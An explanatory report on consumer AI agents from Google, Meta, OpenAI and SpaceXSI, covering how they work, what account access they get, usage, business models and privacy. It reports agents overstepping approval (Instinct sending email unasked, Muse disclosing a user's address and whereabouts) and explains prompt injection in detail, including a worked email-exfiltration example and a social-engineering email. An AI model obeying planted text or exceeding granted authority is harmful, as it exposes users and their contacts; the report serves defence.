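# Consumer AI Agents from Large Technology Companies: Access, Usefulness and Security Risk

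## What consumer AI agents are and how they reached the public

A consumer AI agent is a program that carries out errands for a member of the public, such as answering email, booking travel or buying groceries, by working in that person's own accounts. During 2025 and 2026, large technology companies put these agents into browsers, phones and messaging apps. By December 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) each offered one, in some cases free. Giving an agent more access, such as to a mailbox, makes it more useful, but also increases the damage it can do if it makes a mistake or an outsider takes control of it.

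### The language model, the loop and the tools

Every AI agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. A language model on its own only produces text. A chatbot displays that text and waits for the next message. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions for a user as well as answer questions. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes a chatbot as something people talk to and an agent as something that fills the cart or books the table for them.

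A tool is an operation that ordinary software around the model can perform on request, such as searching the web, opening a page or sending a message. Developers give the model written descriptions of the available tools and a fixed format for requesting one. In each pass through the loop, the software combines the user's request, the tool descriptions and whatever has happened so far into the model's input. The model then plans the next step in writing and requests a tool. The software performs the operation and adds the result to the input for the next pass. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the software pauses it to get the user's approval.

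Many tools work through connectors, which let an agent use an outside service such as email, a calendar or a shop account. *Meet Tasks in Gemini* lists connectors for Google's own Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Maps and for more than 50 outside apps, including OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Instacart for groceries. All of these connectors are off until the user turns them on. If a service has no connector, an agent can use its website through a browser, clicking and typing much as a person would. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) promotes this ability as a way to use sites that offer no interface for other programs. Some agents can also make phone calls.

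Most of the 2026 products also run in the background. The loop runs on the company's servers, usually inside a virtual machine (a software-defined computer kept separate from others on the same hardware), so the work continues after the user closes the app or switches off the phone. Users of Google's agent can schedule a task, such as a summary of the week's email every Monday at nine, or set a condition that starts one. Other agents start some jobs unprompted. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the store's price-match policy, and begins a refund request once the user approves.

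This kind of work depends on stored information. Meta's agent, Muse, stores details a user has mentioned only once, such as a friend's diet, and uses them in later tasks. Hobbyists' agents commonly have a text file of standing instructions, often named soul.md. MK explains that this file sets out how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose a friend emails an invitation to dinner for four on Friday at a named Italian restaurant and asks the recipient to book. The recipient uses Google's agent and has switched on its connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and OpenTable. The recipient forwards the email to the agent and asks it to arrange the dinner.

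The software puts that line, the text of the email and the list of tools in the model's input. The model outputs the day, the number of guests and the name of the restaurant, along with a note that the email gives no time and a request to check the calendar for Friday evening. The calendar shows a meeting until 6:30. The software adds that entry to the input and runs the model again, and the model outputs a request to search OpenTable for a table for four after 7:00. The search returns openings at 7:15 and 9:00.

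The email doesn't show which of these the party would prefer, so the model should ask the user. Google designed its agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous and to seek confirmation before it presses a "buy" button, according to Google vice president Josh Woodward in Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026). The user chooses a quarter past seven. The model requests the booking and OpenTable returns a confirmation. In two more passes, the model adds the dinner to the calendar and replies to the friend. In the last pass, it writes the user a short message, which ends the loop.

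Arranging one dinner took seven passes, during which the agent read the user's mail and diary, committed the user to a booking, and wrote to someone else in the user's name. The model only wrote requests, which the surrounding software carried out, so a check can be placed between the request and the action. The friend's email entered the model through the same input as the user's instruction.

Woodward's own example from the launch of the free version was a harder task because the agent had to make phone calls. When the engine light came on in the family's minivan, Woodward asked for an early Friday service appointment. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), the agent found the two nearest dealerships on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to the calendar, all in under five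 minutes. This is a company executive's demonstration, so it shows what the product can do but not how often it succeeds.

### From agent browsers to free products

The first agents that large numbers of people could try worked in a browser. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which controlled a browser on OpenAI's own servers, to its $200-a-month subscribers. The AI search company Perplexity released Comet in July, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October. Both were browsers with a built-in agent that could act on sites where the user was already logged in. Microsoft added an experimental Copilot Mode to its Edge browser in the summer of 2025. Amazon began giving American customers Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant that could book and order things. Apple postponed a new Siri designed to take actions across apps.

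The template for the always-on assistant came from hobbyists. OpenClaw is an open-source agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger. He joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation now looks after the project. MK describes how people install OpenClaw, or a similar agent called Hermes from the company Nous Research, on their own hardware or a cheap rented server. They connect it to their messaging apps, calendar, email and files, and largely leave it to work alone. One user, the IT consultant Danny John Kurian in Bengaluru, has it summarise the previous day's important email and vacuum particular rooms at home, and is building a module that tracks the expiry dates of groceries. By May 2026, Hermes users had collected 276 such uses in one discussion thread.

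OpenClaw already had most of what the large companies later sold. Its agent ran continuously, connected to a person's accounts, and took instructions by text message. But users had to set up and maintain a server, which the commercial products made unnecessary. Meta promised at launch that anyone could use Muse "out of the box, no technical experience required".

Google showed its consumer AI agent, Gemini Spark, at its developer conference in May 2026. Days later it opened Spark to American subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan (Android Authority, 2026). Ultra subscribers in most other countries got access from 14 July, and American subscribers of the cheaper AI Pro plan from 16 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). At the end of July, Google extended access to Pro subscribers in more than 160 other countries, as Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced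 in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. Google also connected Spark to Auto Browse, the Chrome feature that works through websites on a user's behalf, though at first only in the United States.

Auto Browse, which can compare hotels, fill in forms and move through booking pages, reached Android phones on 18 August. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it, while everyone in the United States got Gemini in Chrome, which summarises pages and answers questions about them.

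Google changed Spark's name to "Tasks" in October, and *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Tasks was free in six countries. The abilities with the most direct consequences were still available only in the United States. Europa Press lists calling businesses, making purchases through Google Pay, and logging in to accounts with passwords the user has saved with Google.

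Meta released Muse on 8 September with a free tier. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, as they would a friend. Meta says it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. In November, Meta added phone calls.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", named agents that take assignments by text message or through the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that the first users were subscribers to the Pro plan, at $200 a month, and the Business Premium plan, and that each got one dot. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes an early trial by the journalist Casey Newton. The dot turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule and helped complete an insurance broker's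 form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed, though the testing was limited.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its $20 Plus plan, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). It also extended dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which it had left out in September. Forlini had suggested that strict privacy law might explain the omission. Google had also kept Spark out of those places, along with Nigeria, in July, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026).

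Grok Bot is the most office-oriented of these agents. Its maker, which went by SpaceXAI in August and SpaceXSI by October, released a test version on 11 August. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), the company added the bot to more subscription plans ten days later, including every team plan for Cursor, its tool for programmers. A user can run several bots at once and put them in a group chat, where they pass work to one another. The full release on 2 November, described in SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), let whole teams share a bot and bring it into video calls. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also aimed its October agent, Claude Duet, at businesses and professionals.

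| Product | Released | Who can use it | Price | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Browse in Chrome (Google) | 18 August 2026 on Android | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US | $20 a month for Pro, $100 to $200 for Ultra (July prices) | Works through websites: comparisons, forms, reservations | Sood |
| Tasks in Gemini, formerly Gemini Spark (Google) | May 2026; free since 17 November | Adults in the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea; subscribers in some other countries | Free in the six countries | Email, calendar, documents, scheduled jobs; calls and purchases in the US | Google |
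| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | The US at launch, Canada by October | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | Email, travel, shopping, negotiation, calls | Meta |
| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | Plus, Pro and business subscribers worldwide since 2 December | From $20 a month | Follows projects, drafts email, watches prices and bills | OpenAI |
| Grok Bot (SpaceXSI) | 11 August 2026; full release 2 November | Subscribers to various Grok and Cursor plans | Part of a subscription | Office work in the user's own apps, alone or in teams of bots | SpaceXAI |

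The Google subscription prices come from *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* (Moon, 2026). The prices in the table fell quickly. Google moved its agent from its most expensive plan to free access in six months, and OpenAI cut the lowest price for a dot from $200 to $20 a month in nine weeks.

### How many people use them

Far more people have access to consumer AI agents than use them, and the companies publicise access more readily than use. Newsroom America repeats Google's figure of "hundreds of millions" of people for the free version of Tasks. That figure is the number of people who could turn the feature on, whether or not they have.

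The best usage figures are for Muse, and they come from three sources. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal Meta data from around the beginning of October. More than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way. This gap is peculiar to agents, because a person can presumably read what an agent has done in the background without giving it an instruction that week.

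Three weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave investors a larger number. He said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, fewer than one in a thousand of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day, although Meta had opened Muse in only those two countries.

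The market-research firm Sensor Tower made a broadly similar estimate of 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days of the launch, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million that fast. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of American users were still with the app after seven days, and that Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. Promotion on that scale increases downloads, so the retention figure and the daily share are better guides to whether people find the agent worth keeping. Zuckerberg considers the daily share strong, at more than twice the level at which Meta's social network Threads began.

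Users who stay give the agent consequential tasks. Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and the average purchase exceeds $200. In the first week, Meta had to arrange higher credit limits with the payment company Stripe because users spent more than expected. Plaid, whose software links bank accounts to other services, told Meta it had never seen such activity on any service. Meta did not give the number of purchases, so total spending through Muse is unknown. After shopping, people most often connect Muse to email, calendars and other productivity services.

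### What the companies expect to earn

Running an agent costs far more than answering a question, because a single errand can require many calls to the model and background jobs keep making calls while the user is away. Companies can recover this cost directly through subscriptions. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*) that the free tier would be enough for most people and that the paid tiers help cover the computing costs of heavy users.

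OpenAI has so far relied on subscriptions alone. It plans to sell additional dots to people who want more than the one their plan includes, but it has not named a price. Newsroom America quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". SpaceXSI bundles its agent with other products. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of the social network X in a range of plans from free to $200 a month, with no separate charge for Grok Bot. Google says Tasks is meant to save users time and money, but the free version also steers purchases through Google Pay and receipts into Google Wallet, two other services that Google wants people to use.

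Meta has set out the most detailed revenue plan, which depends on purchases. It plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on transactions the agent helps bring about. It also plans to sell subscriptions to people who want the most advanced models and to companies that use Muse for work. Zuckerberg told investors that Americans who already use Muse each bring in several hundred dollars a year through Meta's older apps, and that Muse should eventually earn more than that per person because of the commerce already passing through it. Muse is currently expensive to run. Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and is meanwhile funding its growth from its core advertising business.

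Advertising is a smaller and less settled part of the plan. At launch, Axios reported that Muse carried no advertisements, and Meta promised not to share conversations with its advertising systems. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg described a future option for people who want Muse to improve the content and advertisements they see elsewhere on Meta's apps. That option is compatible with Meta's promise as long as it stays voluntary.

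With a transaction fee, Meta earns nothing from a user who lets Muse read email but never lets it pay. The company therefore has a financial interest in users giving Muse access to their money, regardless of how much they benefit. Meta also needs companies that will sell to an agent, and some will not. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*), and United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform.

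## What access agents are given and what it exposes

Payment is only one kind of access that people give their agents. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, comparing the use of an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". She told the Associated Press that the choice of keys determines both how helpful and how risky the agent is. Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage an agent could do with its access if it failed or an outsider took control of it.

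The table lists the main kinds of access, from least to most powerful. The order is rough, since a mailbox full of medical letters may be worth more to a thief than a card with a $100 limit.

| Access | A task it makes possible | How the user grants it | What a failure could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one page | Summarising an article | The browser, or an extension, passes the page to the agent | Whatever the page shows |
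| Reading a mailbox | Finding an old invoice | A permission token from the email provider | Years of letters, bank notices, password-reset links |
| Sending messages | Answering an invitation | A token that covers sending | Everyone the user knows, and promises in the user's name |
| Logged-in sessions and saved passwords | Changing a booking on a site that has no connector | A browser in which the user is already logged in | Nearly anything the user can do on those sites |
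| Paying | Buying groceries | A stored card or a payment service | Money up to the card's limit or the account's balance |
| Reading all files on a computer | Finding a lost contract | An operating-system setting | Documents, message archives, other programs' credentials |
| Controlling the screen | Working in a program that has no connector | Operating-system settings for viewing the screen and for clicking and typing | Anything the user could do at the keyboard |

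### Pages, mailboxes and messages

The browser extension an agent uses to read a page often has permission to read every page the user opens, so it can leak far more than an agent that reads only a single page. Fortune (2025) reported that the extension of Phia, a shopping agent, was collecting the full code of pages its users visited. A researcher opened an account at the online bank Revolut with the extension installed and found that it had logged that activity too. Three other researchers reproduced the finding. Phia removed the feature after hearing from the researcher, but it didn't tell its users or confirm what had happened to the data it had already collected.

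Users normally give an agent access to their mailbox through a token instead of sharing their password. The agent's software sends the user to a page run by the email provider, which lists the permissions the software is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues the token, a string of characters tied to those permissions. The software attaches the token to each later request, and the provider's servers reject anything the permissions don't cover. Google has separate Gmail permissions for viewing messages, viewing only their headers and labels, sending messages, and both reading and sending them. Another allows permanent deletion.

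The viewing permission covers the entire mailbox, and most of its contents have nothing to do with any given task. Fortune (2026) mentions bank notifications and personal correspondence. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* adds Social Security numbers, passwords and health information. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so a person who controls an agent with mailbox access may be able to get into other accounts.

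An agent with permission to send email can finish an exchange on the user's behalf. Its failures can also reach other people, who will tend to trust a message from the user's own address. Every Google permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so a user who wants an agent to write replies but never send them has to rely on the agent's own software to hold them back. Google's servers will not stop a message if that software fails.

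The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, has an August 2026 entry on Instinct, an assistant made by the start-up Spear Street Technology. Instinct reportedly sent an email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, without approval. In a more alarming case, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and then said Robb was at home. Robb learned of the deal only after the buyer turned up late at night. Robb had saved the address as a pickup point in the Marketplace profile and had chosen "always allow" when first connecting Muse.

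### Sessions, cards and whole computers

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every request, so the site keeps treating whoever controls that browser as the user. This is called a logged-in session, and an agent working in the browser can use every session that is open there. Google's July update let Spark use these sessions and saved passwords in Chrome if the user agreed. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of writing to landlords about apartments the user has bookmarked. Sood was reluctant to grant the access because many people also keep their payment methods and browsing history in Chrome.

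A logged-in session restricts an agent's access much less precisely than a token does. Once logged in, a user can usually read, write, cancel and change settings, so an agent using that session only to check a delivery date can also cancel the order. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, but this protects the user less if the agent can fill in the saved password.

An agent may be able to pay with a card number, a shop account with a saved card, or a service such as Google Pay. If it pays without asking for confirmation, losses can reach the card's limit or the account's balance. Linking the card account also exposes past spending. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the entire transaction history almost instantly.

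Operating systems normally keep programs out of one another's data. On a Mac, a setting called Full Disk Access lifts much of that protection for a chosen program, which can then read mail, messages, browsing history and ordinary documents. Users and companies sometimes disagree about whether a user has granted this access. The *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten reported that Meta's Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that a user would have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had done neither. Apple announced new controls on this kind of access soon afterwards.

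An agent that controls the screen works from screenshots, and the operating system treats its clicks and keystrokes much like the user's own, so it can use almost any program a person can. Muse's iPhone app cannot do this because Apple confines each iPhone app to a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the phone. The Mac app can, and *I'll Wait* (Gruber, 2026) explains that Meta offers it on the web because Apple's Mac App Store generally bars apps with such powers. Gruber would not let a stranger use his Mac for even a minute while he watched, and sees no reason to let an agent use it unwatched, though he might try one on a separate Mac. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information.

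### Why an agent looks like its user

All of these grants let the agent act with its user's rights at the service it contacts. When Gmail receives a request to send a message, its servers check that the token is valid and covers sending, and then send the message. They cannot check whether the user wanted it sent. The token does identify the program that made the request. However, an agent working in the user's own browser returns the same cookie as the user would, so the site may be able to distinguish them only by signs of automation, such as the speed of the clicks.

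Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that if text planted by an attacker leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator could not distinguish the theft from an ordinary task using that log alone. A user would have the same difficulty showing a shop or a bank that a purchase was the agent's mistake.

A human assistant at a company usually has a separate login with fewer rights than the manager's, so the company can see who did what and can close the assistant's account without affecting the manager's. Anthropic uses part of this arrangement in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay outside Cowork's virtual machine, which receives a token with reduced rights for each session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own credentials. It has not decided whether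 agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and expects the answer may be a blend of the two.

The word "agent" can also mislead people about whose interests the software serves. A human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, typically has a legal duty to the client. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), points out that an AI agent has no such duty to work in its user's best interest. The services it contacts still treat its requests as the user's.

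### A simple model of expected loss

Three quantities determine roughly how much an agent's failures will cost over a period such as a year:

**expected loss = number of risky encounters × chance of failure in each × damage reachable**

A risky encounter is any occasion when the agent could go wrong, such as an ambiguous request or an email containing planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection). The damage reachable is the blast radius expressed in money. Few failures cause that much damage, so the result is an upper limit on the expected loss.

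The numbers in this example are invented. An agent reads its user's email, meets 20 risky messages a year and fails on 1% of them. If it can only read, the worst outcome is a wrong summary that makes the user miss a bill and pay a $50 late fee. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $50, or $10 a year. The user then lets the agent send email too. A failure could now send private documents to a stranger or commit the user to something, at a cost of up to $2,000. The agent is as reliable as before and reads the same messages, but the expected loss rises to 20 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $400 a year. Permission to send is worth granting if it saves the user more than $390 a year in time and trouble.

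The $10 figure is based on the assumption that a read-only agent has no other way to pass information on. If the agent can also open web pages, it can leak private text in its requests to those pages, and the potential damage is much closer to that of an agent that can send messages.

A year later, the company releases a model that fails on 0.2% of risky encounters, a fifth of the earlier rate. This reassures the user, who lets it work on logged-in websites and pay by card. It now has 100 risky encounters a year, because web pages can mislead it as well as emails. A failure could now cost $10,000.

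| Invented case | Risky encounters a year | Chance of failure | Damage reachable | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads email | 20 | 1% | $50 | $10 |
| Reads and sends email | 20 | 1% | $2,000 | $400 |
| Newer agent that also uses websites and pays | 100 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The newer agent is five times as reliable, but its expected loss is five times as high because its wider access multiplied both the number of encounters and the damage per failure by five. To keep the expected loss at $400, the chance of failure would have had to fall to 0.04%, or one in 2,500 encounters.

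Anthropic describes the same two trends in its own work. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the damage a failure could in theory cause keeps growing with the models' abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants that access routinely, and its developers get more done. The decision may still be right, since the risk model includes only losses and the gains may be larger. But a lower failure rate alone does not show that an agent has become safer to use.

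Averages also don't show how losses are spread over time. In the last row, most years would pass without a failure, but a single failure could cost $10,000, which many households could not afford. Other harms, such as a stranger at the door late at night, have no obvious price.

### What revoking access leaves behind

Revoking an agent's access token stops it from reading more data but does not delete copies its maker already holds. Bagheri told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen, and that developers can be unclear about how they store it.

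AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* reports that Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the assistant Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later, Instinct summarised some of her emails. The connector was off, and Instinct held no emails from after the disconnection. It was using copies it had kept for searching.

Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after that incident, disconnecting Google in the settings does not delete the data Instinct has already collected. To remove it, users have to request deletion or close their Instinct account. Instinct does not train AI models on data it receives from Google Workspace. It does train them on other information that users share, unless they opt out, and it may keep using models it trained before they opted out. Similarly, Grantham-Philips reports that users of OpenAI's dots can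 switch off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, but that OpenAI does not automatically delete what the dot has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to delete it, though their rights vary with where they live.

Long-term memory adds to what a failure can expose, even if the user grants no new permission. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, and every night it analyses the day's conversations. It is instructed to infer goals the user has "not said out loud" and to work out which prompts the user responds to. An intruder who obtained these pages would not have to search thousands of emails, and would also get Muse's inferences, which the emails don't contain.

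Meta did not dispute these findings. It told Time that users control how much access Muse has and can tell it to "forget" particular things. Doing so does not necessarily delete the chat message where the user first mentioned them, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. Users can delete their message history separately. Meta keeps each user's data in a separate virtual machine, but it collects lessons from Muse agents after removing identifying details. It has promised encryption that would prevent even Meta from accessing the data, but had not released it by early October.

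An attack can also persist in an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that if planted instructions get into stored memory, the software loads them again each time the agent starts.

### Friends and colleagues who never agreed

An inbox contains mostly other people's writing. When an agent reads it, Rivera said, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you", whether or not they agreed to that. A friend who sends a dinner invitation, a colleague who emails about a salary or a relative who mentions a diagnosis is not asked to approve the agent's access and cannot switch off the connector.

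An agent with a memory like Muse's can hold much more in its files than any one message contains. Time found that Muse's pages on a user's contacts record how they met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Some of these contacts have never used Muse. Meta says Muse remembers information about others that the user chooses to share, but those people have no part in the choice, and most will not know about it. If several of a person's friends use Muse, each friend's agent may be building its own description of that person.

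In the invented example, a user who weighs $390 of added loss against a year of saved time counts only their own losses. If the agent leaks the mailbox, everyone who wrote to the user may lose something too.

### When less access would do

Many errands require less access than people give their agents. In the dinner example, the recipient had already forwarded the invitation to the agent. To reply, the agent needed only permission to send email, not to read the rest of the mailbox.

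*How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes how a user can limit Muse's access to email by giving it its own address and forwarding only particular messages. *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, similarly had an agent book a rental car without access to his Avis account. Sullivan's rental suggests that a login is often a convenience rather than a requirement, although the same article claims that an agent needs a credit card and an airline login to book a flight. Sullivan advises early users to "start narrow" and widen access only as they come to trust the agent.

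Developers can also request narrower access. An agent that reports which senders fill up an inbox needs only the message headers. Gmail add-ons can request permission to view messages only while the user is interacting with the add-on. Google's *Restricted scope verification* tells developers not to request full access to a mailbox for an app that only sends occasional emails. Anthropic lets Claude Cowork users choose which folder the agent can work in and whether it can only read the files, change but not delete them, or change and delete them.

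OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT to read data from another service without asking but require approval before making changes. This is useful, but weaker than an access token with narrow permissions, because the setting doesn't change what the other service permits. ChatGPT's own software has to enforce the approval requirement.

Some tasks need wide access. An agent cannot report everything urgent in a mailbox if it sees only the messages its user forwards, and it cannot watch for price drops on past purchases without some record of them. Fortune (2026) reports a Google survey in which 85% of users found AI in Gmail most helpful when it drew on their own content to write replies. Google presented the figure while launching such features, and the survey question did not measure how much of that content the AI needed.

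In other cases, companies bundle access to several apps, so users can't grant it only for the one they want help with. Linking Google Workspace to Instinct opens Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks together. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained in June that people who wanted Gemini's help in Docs and Sheets had to accept it in Gmail as well.

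## How outsiders take over an agent through what it reads

If an agent can read its user's mailbox, anyone who knows the user's email address can send it text. The agent reads a stranger's message through the same connector as a friend's. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing text in content an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks a person into giving away a password or a card number. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need the password, because the agent already has access to the user's accounts.

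### Instructions and data in one stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned as one sequence of text. Markers in the sequence show where the user's words end and an email begins. However, the model gives the user's words more weight only because it learned to in training, and nothing outside the model enforces that priority.

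Developers train AI models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and OpenAI has published research on how to do it. But this training gives a model only a tendency, which the right wording can overcome. TechRadar reports that the core of the problem is that AI cannot distinguish between an instruction and data, which is a little too strong given this training.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to respond to the emails that arrived overnight. One of them is from an attacker. The software fetches the new messages with the user's token and adds all their text to the model's input. If the attacker's text misleads the model, it next requests a search of the mailbox for bank statements. The email provider returns them because the token covers the whole mailbox. The model then requests a reply to the attacker containing the statements, and the provider sends it because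 the token also covers sending. The agent then works through the rest of the mail and tells the user that it has finished.

The attacker in this example never logs in, and the agent sends the statements by a route the user has allowed. The user may not see the text that caused the theft, because an attacker can hide it, for example with white text on a white background.

### Why one patch does not end it

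Software engineers have solved a similar problem in databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a website's name or address box, and badly written software passes it to the database as part of the site's own command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Once they do this everywhere on the site, rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker.

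A language model has no such separation. Even a perfect separation would cause trouble, because users want agents to act on what they read. When a friend's email asks the user to book a table for four on Friday, a useful agent books it. An attacker's email also makes a request, and no marker in the text can determine which of the two requests the user would want the agent to carry out.

A company can train its model against known attacks or add a classifier, a separate program that looks for suspicious text. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can reword the text and try again. The company can also close a specific route through which data leaked. This is more like an ordinary patch, but it leaves other routes open. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

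### Sources, sinks and plausible stories

If some malicious text will always get through, developers need to know what else an attack requires. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, such as an email the agent will read. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both, so a developer can stop an attack by blocking either one.

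A consumer agent may read sources such as emails, web pages, product reviews, calendar invitations and phone notifications. Each new connector may add to its attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can try to influence or break into a system.

Sinks are easier to overlook. Sending an email obviously passes information on, but so can opening a web page or loading an image. The request sends the full web address to the site's server, and that address can contain text copied from a mailbox.

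OpenAI also says attackers have changed what they write. In early attacks, someone could add commands to a Wikipedia article for any AI agent that opened the page, and models often followed them. Newer models are less vulnerable to blunt commands, and the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up information or access.

The article's main example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with a short list of tasks. One task is for the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to what the email presents as a compliance system. The email also states that the assistant already has full authorisation to do this. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked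 it to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to a new employee process.

That figure applies to one email and one request that matched unusually well, because the user had asked for thorough work on the subject the attacker had chosen. It is not the general success rate of attacks on ChatGPT, and OpenAI reports that the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of. But an attacker can guess a likely subject, and many users make broad requests. In 2025, OpenAI warned against telling an agent to review all emails and take "whatever action is needed", because broader instructions make it easier for planted text to pass as part of the job.

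An email like this is also hard to filter out. It contains no strange formatting and no order to ignore earlier instructions. To recognise it as an attack, a classifier would have to determine whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system. OpenAI considers this as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

It proposes treating the agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious emails instead of relying on the worker's judgement alone. The comparison is a good argument for limits, but it understates how exposed an agent is. Human workers differ in what they will believe, whereas millions of people may use the same model, so an email that fools it in one person's inbox has a fair chance of fooling it in many others.

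### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Source-sink analysis describes how an attacker gets in and how information gets out, but it doesn't single out what there is to steal. The programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" also covers that, referring to the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent. The agent answering the overnight email had all three, and the theft would have failed if any one had been missing.

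Meta turned this idea into a design rule in October 2025, drawing also on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
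- It can change things or communicate externally.

A session here is the period during which the model works from the same accumulated input, and a new session starts with none. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as communicating. An attacker could use a web page to trick an agent into deleting its user's photographs, which would harm the user even if no private data reached an outsider.

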